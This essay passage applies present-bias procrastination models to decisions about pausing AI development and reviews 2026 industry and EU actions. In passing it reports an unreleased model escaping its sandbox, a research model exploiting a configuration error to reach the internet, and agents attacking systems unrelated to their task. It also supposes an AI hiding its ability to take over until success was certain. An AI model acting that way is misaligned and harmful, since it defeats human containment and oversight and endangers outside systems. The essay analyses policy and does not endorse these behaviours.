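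A naive planner may not follow this order. Suppose a modest measure costs 0.2 per cent of a year's consumption and yields a benefit of 0.6 per cent a year, while the full pause costs 2 per cent in one quarter and yields 1.8 per cent a year. If the modest measure were the only option, the planner would adopt it at once. If the planner can do only one of the two, it plans the full pause for next quarter and never does either. This is the menu effect from the earlier example.

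The planner makes the same mistake even if it can adopt the modest measure now and still order the full pause later. It expects the pause to replace the measure next quarter, so it compares the measure's cost of 0.2 with a single quarter's benefit, which feels like 0.1, and decides the measure isn't worth setting up. It reasons the same way every quarter, so people get neither form of protection.

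If the planner had a more realistic timetable, and thought it couldn't order the full pause for another three quarters, it would adopt the modest measure straight away. It would adopt measures that cost almost nothing whatever its timetable, because their benefits cover their costs within a quarter.

### How long is "now" for a government?

The examples so far assume that a cost feels immediate for one quarter. The next table varies the length of this "now", keeping β at 0.7, ordinary discounting at about 3 per cent a year and the total cost at 2 per cent. It gives the smallest yearly benefit that makes a naive planner act at once. The planner makes one decision in each "now", and the benefits start in the period after the pause ends.

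| Length of "now" | Whole cost falls at the start | Cost spread evenly over a year |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 10.4% | 0.94% |
| One quarter | 3.5% | 0.94% |
| One year | 0.94% | 0.94% |
| Four-year term | 0.31% | 0.31% |

When the cost falls at the start, whether the pause happens depends on how long "now" lasts. A planner whose "now" is a month or a quarter puts off the pause that brings 1.8 per cent a year forever, while one whose "now" is a year orders it at once. Even a pause that removed half of Jones's baseline risk, worth 9 per cent a year, would never happen if "now" were a month.

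Spreading the cost over a year removes most of this sensitivity. A planner with a shorter "now" saves less by postponing one instalment, but also loses less benefit by waiting, in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel for any "now" of up to a year. Whether politicians think in months or quarters therefore matters a great deal for a pause with a large initial shock, but hardly at all for one whose cost builds up evenly and which continues to its end once ordered.

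The β-δ formula doesn't determine which row of the table to use. *Value Maximization under Stochastic Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2024) describes a version by Harris and Laibson in which the present ends at a random moment, as it did for the planners in Li and colleagues' climate model. This suits a government better, since a minister can lose office at any time. A naive planner who must pay the whole cost, c, at the start, and who expects an unbiased successor to pause at once, will pause only if the yearly benefit is at least c × [(1 − β)/L + r], where L is the average length of the present in years and r is the yearly discount rate. This minimum is about 2.5 per cent a year if the present lasts three months on average, and about 0.2 per cent if it lasts four years. These figures are lower than those in the table, partly because benefits that arrive before the present ends count in full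 in this version, but they depend just as strongly on the length of the present.

One could argue for almost any row. A company that reports its profits every quarter may care most about losses that fall before the next report. A finance minister may think in annual budgets. A president may treat the whole term as the present in its first year but care about little beyond election day a month before an election.

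As with the monthly task, the result also depends on how often the planner can decide. If the planner could order a pause only once a year, say in the annual budget, and the cost still fell in one quarter, the threshold would drop from 3.5 to about 0.93 per cent, and the planner would order the 1.8 per cent pause at the first budget. This works only if the planner believes the next chance is a year away. A government that can reopen the question whenever it likes would again compare pausing this quarter with pausing the next.

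## Good reasons to pause later, and how they differ from procrastination

In the last examples, the planner's delay was procrastination because pausing at once was best by the planner's own long-run standard. Many people who favour an AI pause think that, in reality, a pause at some later stage would do more good than one today. If they are right, a government that waits isn't procrastinating, provided it does pause when that stage arrives.

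### Four reasons to wait

Researchers could use a pause to learn how to control AI, and they may learn more each month if they have more capable models to study. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 essay, calls a pause timed this way a "surgical pause" and asks which six months would be best for a six-month pause. More capable models might also do some of the research themselves. These are good reasons to wait if the better research outweighs the danger that builds up in the meantime, and if people can still stop later, which Dickens doubts. AI that speeds up safety research also speeds up work on more capable AI, probably even more, because progress in capability is easier to measure. If AI let someone in a garage do what once took a team of PhDs, secret research would be much harder to catch.

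Another argument is that willingness to pause is limited, so nobody should use it up early. This is most convincing for a single company. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival can stop for about six months in total before the rival catches up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends by itself, though he notes that any current lead is only a few months. Dickens doubts that a company would use its lead this way. It would have to accept a sure loss of profit to avoid a disaster that might not happen, and would be under great pressure to believe the disaster unlikely.

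The argument is weaker for governments, because political support doesn't run out the way a lead does. Support may grow as AI becomes more alarming, or shrink as AI becomes more valuable.

Some people argue for waiting because today's systems are not yet dangerous enough for a pause to prevent much harm, and it would sacrifice growth. This argument weakens as models improve. Even in 2023, *We're not ready* objected that training slightly larger models added to the risk, because if thieves stole a model and spread it, others might later find ways to make it more dangerous. But the essay also warned that campaigning for an immediate pause might produce only a partial one, in some countries but not others.

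Finally, an early pause might discredit later ones. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, since people might conclude that it was pointless and be less willing to pause when it would help. But people might call even a well-timed pause needless, because they wouldn't see the disaster it prevented. The risk of discrediting later pauses is therefore a reason to wait only if the danger will be easier to see before a later pause begins.

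### Bostrom's model

Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence makes the most detailed case for a short, late pause. It asks which launch date would give people alive today the longest expected life. The simplest version that allows for waiting assumes that:

- Without superintelligence, 2.5 per cent of people die each year, which gives the average person 40 more years.
- A launch either kills everyone at once or succeeds. If it succeeds, the death rate falls to that of healthy 20-year-olds today, and life expectancy rises to 1,400 years.
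- Safety research reduces the risk of a fatal launch by a fixed proportion each year.
- Future generations don't count.

Waiting makes the launch safer, but people who would have lived for centuries die in the meantime. If m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, it is best to launch as soon as the risk is no higher than

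(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

For example, if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is 0.105 and the threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19 per cent. A risk of 20 per cent takes eight months to fall to the threshold, and a risk of 50 per cent takes 9.4 years.

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait from 5% risk | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% | Highest risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
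| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

Waits are longest when the risk is high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. Waiting gains little if research barely progresses, and the wait ends soon if progress is rapid.

Further assumptions can lengthen or shorten the best wait. When the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, discounting the future at 3 per cent a year lengthens the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, it is best to launch at once. If people also value each extra year of life less the more years they have, the best wait is 1.1 years.

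Excluding future generations matters much more. A reader commenting on the paper reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. In the same example, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years, which reduces the risk at launch to about 6 per cent. Bostrom replied to critics that he doesn't fully endorse counting only existing people, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view.

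Nobody can launch superintelligence yet, so in a fuller version of the model, developers must first build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once AGI exists, because researchers can test the actual system and use it in their work.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 10 per cent for the five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on. If the risk is 20 per cent at the start of the first five years, the best pause after AGI arrives is about four months. If it is 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years, and if it is 80 per cent, three years.

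If the planner can also speed up AGI development, doing so is often optimal in the model. In the 20 per cent case, the best plan is to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch would come four years sooner, at a risk of about 10 per cent instead of 8. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move fast towards AGI and then be ready to pause briefly before full deployment.

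This advice assumes that the catastrophe can happen only at launch, so developers must be able to keep a finished AGI in the laboratory and study it without losing control of it or letting anyone steal it. If building or storing the system is itself dangerous, reaching AGI sooner brings that danger forward. Bostrom does try doubling the ordinary death rate during the pause, which shortens the best pause somewhat. But he assumed the rates of safety progress rather than measuring them, and he says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy, partly because nobody has full control over the timing.

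### The case for pausing as soon as possible

Dickens and Katja Grace both want the world to pause as soon as it can. One reason is that a pause takes time to organise. Governments must build support, work out how to monitor computer chips and negotiate with one another while AI development continues.

One reply is that a government with enough political will could order the few largest American developers to stop almost immediately, and could settle the details later. That may be true of a domestic halt, but an agreement with China would take longer. An emergency stop also requires an early enough warning. An AI system capable of taking over would have reason to hide that ability until it was sure of success, so the warning might never come.

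The right moment is also hard to recognise. To stop at the last safe point, developers would have to know that the current model is safe and the next one isn't.

Better tests would help, and Bostrom includes them in one version of his model. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so a very dangerous system fails repeatedly, but the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk. The best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the scenario with AGI five years away, a planner who doesn't know the initial risk would pause for an average of three years with tests, instead of 1.5 without them, and the average risk at launch would be 11.5 per cent instead of 15.

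The third argument is that a first pause would make a later one easier by creating the necessary institutions and showing the public that governments can control the technology. This contradicts the idea that an early pause would use up political support. The Covid-19 pandemic suggests that both effects are possible. Scientists learned a great deal that would help in another pandemic, but opponents of lockdowns also had years to organise. Whether a first pause helps the next one probably depends on whether people think it worked.

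"Pause now" is also not yet a definite proposal. It could mean a limit on the computing power used to train a model, a ban on new data centres or a halt to all AI research. These would have very different costs, and each would need its own conditions for ending it.

### Objections to a pause at any date

Other people think a pause would be a mistake whenever it came. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose one. He thinks AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected, because scarce computing power limits its speed, several private companies compete at the frontier, and liberal democracies control most of the supply chain. In his view, a pause could destroy these advantages.

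Leicht's main objection to a pause is political. A pause would need support from people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, most of whom have more influence than people worried about catastrophe. Politicians would want a quick success before an election, so they would probably pass a domestic moratorium and leave the international treaty for later. Investment and talent would then move to countries outside the moratorium. Leicht would instead begin with transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, then build up independent auditing, and finally write narrow rules for the problems the auditors find.

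This argument is strong against a unilateral moratorium but weaker against a treaty that all the leading countries have agreed to and can enforce. Leicht considers such a treaty very hard to achieve, but not impossible. He isn't procrastinating by the theory's definition either, because he doesn't plan to pause later.

A temporary pause might also never end. Scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011 became part of a plan to close all the country's nuclear plants. An AI pause could also become permanent if developers had to prove their systems safe, since nobody yet knows how to do that.

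### A plan that the planner keeps

The theory of procrastination helps distinguish a planner with a good reason to wait from one who is procrastinating, though it doesn't establish which of these arguments is right. A consistent planner can name in advance the date or condition for acting, and keeps to it unless something relevant changes.

The planner in Bostrom's simple model is consistent in this sense, because the risk at which it launches doesn't depend on the date. If it calculates in January that it should launch in September, and repeats the calculation in May, the answer is still September. A model that counts only people now alive would recommend the same length of delay each year only if safety research had made no progress in the meantime.

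A naive planner can give the same reason for waiting. In an invented example, two governments each consider a pause that costs 10 in the year it happens, and δ is 1. The pause brings a later benefit of 20 if it happens in year 1 and 26 if it happens in year 2, when better AI will help with safety research. The benefit falls by 2 for each further year of delay, because the growing danger outweighs any further help from AI. One government has no present bias, while the other is naive and has a β of 0.7.

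| Year | Unbiased: pause this year | Unbiased: pause next year | Naive: pause this year | Naive: pause next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16 | 4 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 16 (pauses) | 14 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| 3 | – | – | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| 4 | – | – | 5.4 | 7.0 |

In year 1, both governments could say, "We should pause next year, when AI can help more with safety research." Both would be sincere and right to wait. In year 2, the unbiased government pauses. The naive one has learned nothing new, but it now prefers to pause in year 3, and in year 3 it prefers year 4. It begins to procrastinate only in year 2, so its statement in year 1 gives no sign of the problem.

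A condition works the same way as a date. In a model by Hyndman and Bisin (2020), a task has a deadline and a cost that varies at random, and the agent does best to wait until the cost falls below a threshold. A naive planner announces the threshold that an unbiased planner would use, because it expects to be unbiased by then. But when the time comes, β reduces the future advantage of acting over waiting but not the immediate cost, so the planner's actual threshold is β times the one it announced. With a β of 0.7, a government that promises to pause when the cost falls to 10 will actually wait until it falls to 7.

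A planner who keeps to a plan may still be present-biased. Hyndman and Bisin find that a sophisticated agent, one that knows its own bias, behaves like a consistent agent with a smaller reward for finishing. The sophisticated agent may wait too long, but it can correctly predict the threshold at which it will act.

A planner that misses its date for a pause might have a good reason rather than be procrastinating. For example, a rival may have refused to cooperate. One test is whether the planner would have chosen a later date at the start if it had known about the refusal. Real surprises should sometimes make the date earlier, so a planner whose date only moves later is more likely to be procrastinating. The date of the pause alone reveals little about whether the planner procrastinated, as Heidhues and Strack showed for tasks in general.

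Some reasons for waiting are easier to turn into conditions for pausing than others. Someone who wants more capable AI to help with safety research can list the research tasks it must be able to do. Without such a list, the reason never expires, because next year's AI will always be more helpful. Someone who thinks today's systems are too weak to be dangerous can name a dangerous ability and a test for it. "When we reach AGI" is a poor condition, because people can disagree about whether AGI has arrived. A planner who wants to save political support for a better moment has no such condition to name, and so needs to set a date.

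A planner could also commit in advance. In year 1, both governments in the example would sign a law requiring a pause in year 2, because both prefer to pause that year and expect to keep preferring it. A government might refuse in order to stay free to respond to new information, but the law could list the kinds of information that would justify a delay. The law would make both governments pause on time, though it wouldn't show which one was naive.

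Ending a pause takes the same discipline. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that people might keep postponing the launch of superintelligence, thinking "not today" each time the date arrives, like a swimmer reluctant to enter cold water. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless a single dominant developer or an international body controlled the timing.

In the β-δ formula, the risk of death isn't enough to cause such a delay. A failed launch mainly destroys future years of life, and β reduces their value whether the launch happens now or next quarter. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, a naive planner with a β of 0.7 who decides every quarter would launch at most one quarter late. The pause would go on indefinitely only if launching were very unpleasant on the day itself, for example because of dread or the blame that the person giving the order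 expects to face.

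## Plans to slow AI development and what followed

In the second half of 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies called for slower development, and some of them then acted. The calls and actions have dates, so one can check whether each plan's backers called the measure worthwhile, whether they set a date or condition for it, and whether they then carried it out. A plan would look like procrastination if its backers kept praising the measure but postponed it for no new reason.

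Delay also has other explanations. Rivalry can make each company wait for the others, even if all of them correctly predict their own conduct. New information can turn a sensible plan into a bad one before it is due to take effect. Some announcements are insincere, and a speaker who never planned to act has not mispredicted the future.

The public record is rarely enough to tell these cases apart, because it contains statements and dates but not what a chief executive privately expected to do next quarter. The record is also short, since the main call for a slowdown was less than three months old in early December 2026.

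### The letter of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to immediately pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced such a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and less than four months later announced his own AI company, xAI.

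Most of the companies had never favoured slowing down, so they weren't putting it off. Anthropic is an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. His reasoning supports waiting until models are worth studying, and he thinks they now are. This would count as keeping to a plan only if he had named that condition in 2023.

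That year, Anthropic did promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, TIME reported that the company had dropped this promise, partly because it saw little point in binding itself while its rivals went ahead. The company cancelled the promise rather than postponing it, and competition was a real reason to do so. But such promises are also easiest to make before keeping them requires any sacrifice.

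### An option to pause

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the leading companies work out a coordinated way to slow or stop AI development. Its co-founder Jack Clark and the head of its research institute, Marina Favaro, wrote that it would be good for the world to have this option (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*). They wanted companies to be able to check that their rivals had stopped, because they feared that the "least cautious" developers would otherwise catch up.

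Anthropic clearly thought the option worth having, but it didn't say that anyone should use it yet, so preparing the option wasn't a way of putting off its use. The company promised to help build the necessary systems but set no deadline and didn't say how it would help.

The day before, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had instead published the view that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of development. A company that sincerely thinks this isn't postponing a decision of its own, although its position resembles that of the minister who leaves an unpleasant task to a successor. OpenAI soon went further than this position required.

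### OpenAI stops and restarts

In August, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

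OpenAI announced another pause in late September, according to Yonhap's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026). One of its research models had exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. About four weeks later, on 23 October, the company said it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

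Both times, OpenAI stopped soon after something went wrong instead of promising to stop later, and it restarted after making specific repairs. This is evidence against procrastination. But Reuters and Yonhap both relay OpenAI's own account, so their reports don't establish how much training actually stopped. There was still training to pause in September, so some had either resumed after August or never stopped.

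These pauses are also easier than the ones in the earlier calculations. Closing a gap through which a model has just reached the internet brings much of its benefit within weeks, and leaving it open would immediately draw blame, so even a naive planner might close it at once. OpenAI's conduct is therefore good evidence that it will accept an immediate setback after an accident, as the earlier example of a crisis removing a planner's bias would suggest, but weaker evidence that it would accept one beforehand.

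### A Saturday in September

In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought that if slowing down gained even a year or two, researchers could use the time to make a serious failure much less likely.

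Amodei clearly considered slowing down worthwhile, but he added that it didn't mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe and would let outsiders confirm that they had done so. His plan had three steps:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each company gives a team of outsiders the kind of access that its employees have.
- *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
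- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step "now", while the other two steps depended on other people. The first is also probably the least burdensome, since a company can admit evaluators without delaying any models.

Support came quickly, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). An hour after the essay appeared, Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX, wrote that Amodei was right. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed an hour and a half later. That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

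Altman added that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators. In an interview released the same day, he said the company wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The posts by Musk and Hassabis that Berkowitz quotes mention no specific measure or date, so later conduct could hardly contradict them.

Critics doubted that the companies meant it. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said he would otherwise treat their plans as a bid for regulation that suited them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead may profit from a rule that slows every company. If profit was the motive, inaction afterwards would have been self-interest rather than procrastination.

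Amodei wrote that American developers could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones, or the Chinese projects would pull ahead. The leading country in Gan's two-country model faces the same limit, and it would keep even a developer with no present bias from slowing further.

### Twice as fast as before

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. On 5 November, it published the results of about eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Its main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR estimated that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

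METR's comparison can't show whether Anthropic sped up or slowed down after Amodei called for a slowdown. It compared a whole year with the preceding period, and METR's work at Anthropic ended on 29 October, less than seven weeks after Amodei's essay. Nearly nine-tenths of that year had therefore passed before the essay appeared. Amodei had also given the acceleration as one of his reasons for wanting a slowdown.

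The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The figures cover only well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

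Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason for a company worried about a race, but it leaves the public dependent on METR's judgement.

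METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. In Hyndman and Bisin's model, a naive planner announces one threshold and then holds out for a more demanding one. An honest disagreement about measurement would look the same from outside, and this case may be only that. Either way, a condition works better if someone other than the company decides when it has been met.

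### A delay of six weeks

In late November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The step that he had promised "now" had therefore followed within about eleven weeks. (METR had started its own assessment in August, a month before the promise, so the company wasn't starting from nothing.)

He also repeated that he considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Anthropic might put off a marked slowing, which he does want, but by his account it isn't putting off a complete halt, because it doesn't want one.

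Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reproduces a TechCrunch report on the essay. Anthropic had planned to start pre-training its next model in November but had put this off until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company had also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment, security and similar work. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

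Anthropic's delay of its model is the strongest evidence against procrastination from any company's actions in 2026. Anthropic was already bearing the cost of the delay when Amodei announced it, and no accident had forced the decision. The naive planner in the earlier examples would have released this model and promised to delay the next one.

Six weeks is a short delay, though. If all of Anthropic's progress stopped for six weeks of a year and continued at 1.9 times the old rate for the other 46, the average for the year would still be about 1.7 times the old rate. Progress would have to stop for about 25 weeks to bring the average down to the old rate. This calculation overstates the effect of the delay, because Anthropic's smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, though far from all. The delay is a real sacrifice in a close race, but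 it is much shorter than the year or two he hoped a slowdown would gain. He had written in September that progress would still seem fast.

The gap between what Amodei recommends and what Anthropic does is clearer in a second measure. He proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, which he calls an experiment. This is much like planning to exercise for an hour a day from next month and doing ten minutes today.

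But a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, and a long wait hurts a company less if its rivals have to wait too. Someone without present bias could want 60 days for the whole industry and only 14 for a company acting alone. Detecting present bias would require knowing how long Anthropic would have chosen to wait if it had decided a year in advance, with the same rivals.

A better comparison is the earlier example in which the naive planner refused a modest precaution because it expected to take an ambitious one next quarter. Anthropic adopted the modest measure while asking for the ambitious one. So either it predicts its own future conduct more accurately than that planner does, or it expects Congress to act slowly.

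Mowshowitz (2026) is less charitable in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence and drawing others into the race. He also argues that it accepts near-term costs for safety on some occasions but not others, and the record from June to November supports at least this second claim. Such a company is hard to classify because agents in the theory either act or wait.

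OpenAI published its own principles on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a threshold can be a real condition for stopping. But nobody can be held to a plan based on thresholds until someone has decided where they lie and which safeguards are sufficient.

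### A law whose date moved

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and gave companies until 2 August 2026 to meet its main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's credit. These duties include managing risks, keeping records and arranging for human oversight.

In November 2025, nine months before the deadline, the European Commission proposed to postpone these duties. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the deadline to 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. They gave AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, an extra year, until August 2028.

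The EU AI Act regulates how people use AI and doesn't try to slow the development of more capable systems. But its duties resemble an immediate-cost task, since companies must pay to comply by a set date and the protection comes later. European lawmakers also still treated the rules as worthwhile, since they postponed the duties instead of repealing them.

The main reason given for the delay was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply weren't ready. Enforcing a duty that nobody knows how to meet makes little sense, and the lawmakers of 2024 would probably have chosen a later date if they had foreseen the problem. By that test, the delay had a good reason. But the Commission had itself asked European standards bodies to write these standards, so the problem arose partly within the EU's own process. Companies had also lobbied for a delay because of the cost of compliance,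 which lawmakers must have expected in 2024.

A single postponement made for a reason is weak evidence of procrastination. If lawmakers moved the date again in late 2027, after the standards were finished, the evidence would be much stronger.

### The plans side by side

| Plan | Did its backers call it worthwhile? | Date or condition | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, March 2023 | The signatories did, most laboratories didn't | Immediately | No leading laboratory announced a pause |
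| Anthropic's option to pause, June 2026 | Yes, as an option | None | Rivals endorsed slower development in September |
| OpenAI's pauses, August to October 2026 | Yes | After an incident, until it improved security | OpenAI paused, by its own account |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, September 2026 | Yes | "Now" | Work began by November |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay, November 2026 | Yes | From November to January | The delay was under way when Amodei announced it |
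| Wait of 60 to 90 days before new models help build the next | Yes | When a law requires it | Anthropic chose to wait 14 days |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Yes | August 2026 | Negotiators agreed on December 2027 |

The companies carried out the measures they could take alone and finish within weeks or a few months. The steps that would slow development most depend on a law or on rivals, and nobody has set a date for them. Rivalry explains this division well, because a company that acts alone loses more the longer it does so. The arrangement would also suit a naive planner, who could keep putting off a plan that has no date.

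The only clear missed date in the table is the European one, which was set in a statute, so the delay was public. Companies risk less embarrassment because they mostly announce a measure when they are ready to take it. Anthropic's next model is a partial exception. If pre-training starts in January with the security work unfinished, and the company promises to finish it before the following model, its conduct will fit the theory of procrastination better than it does now.
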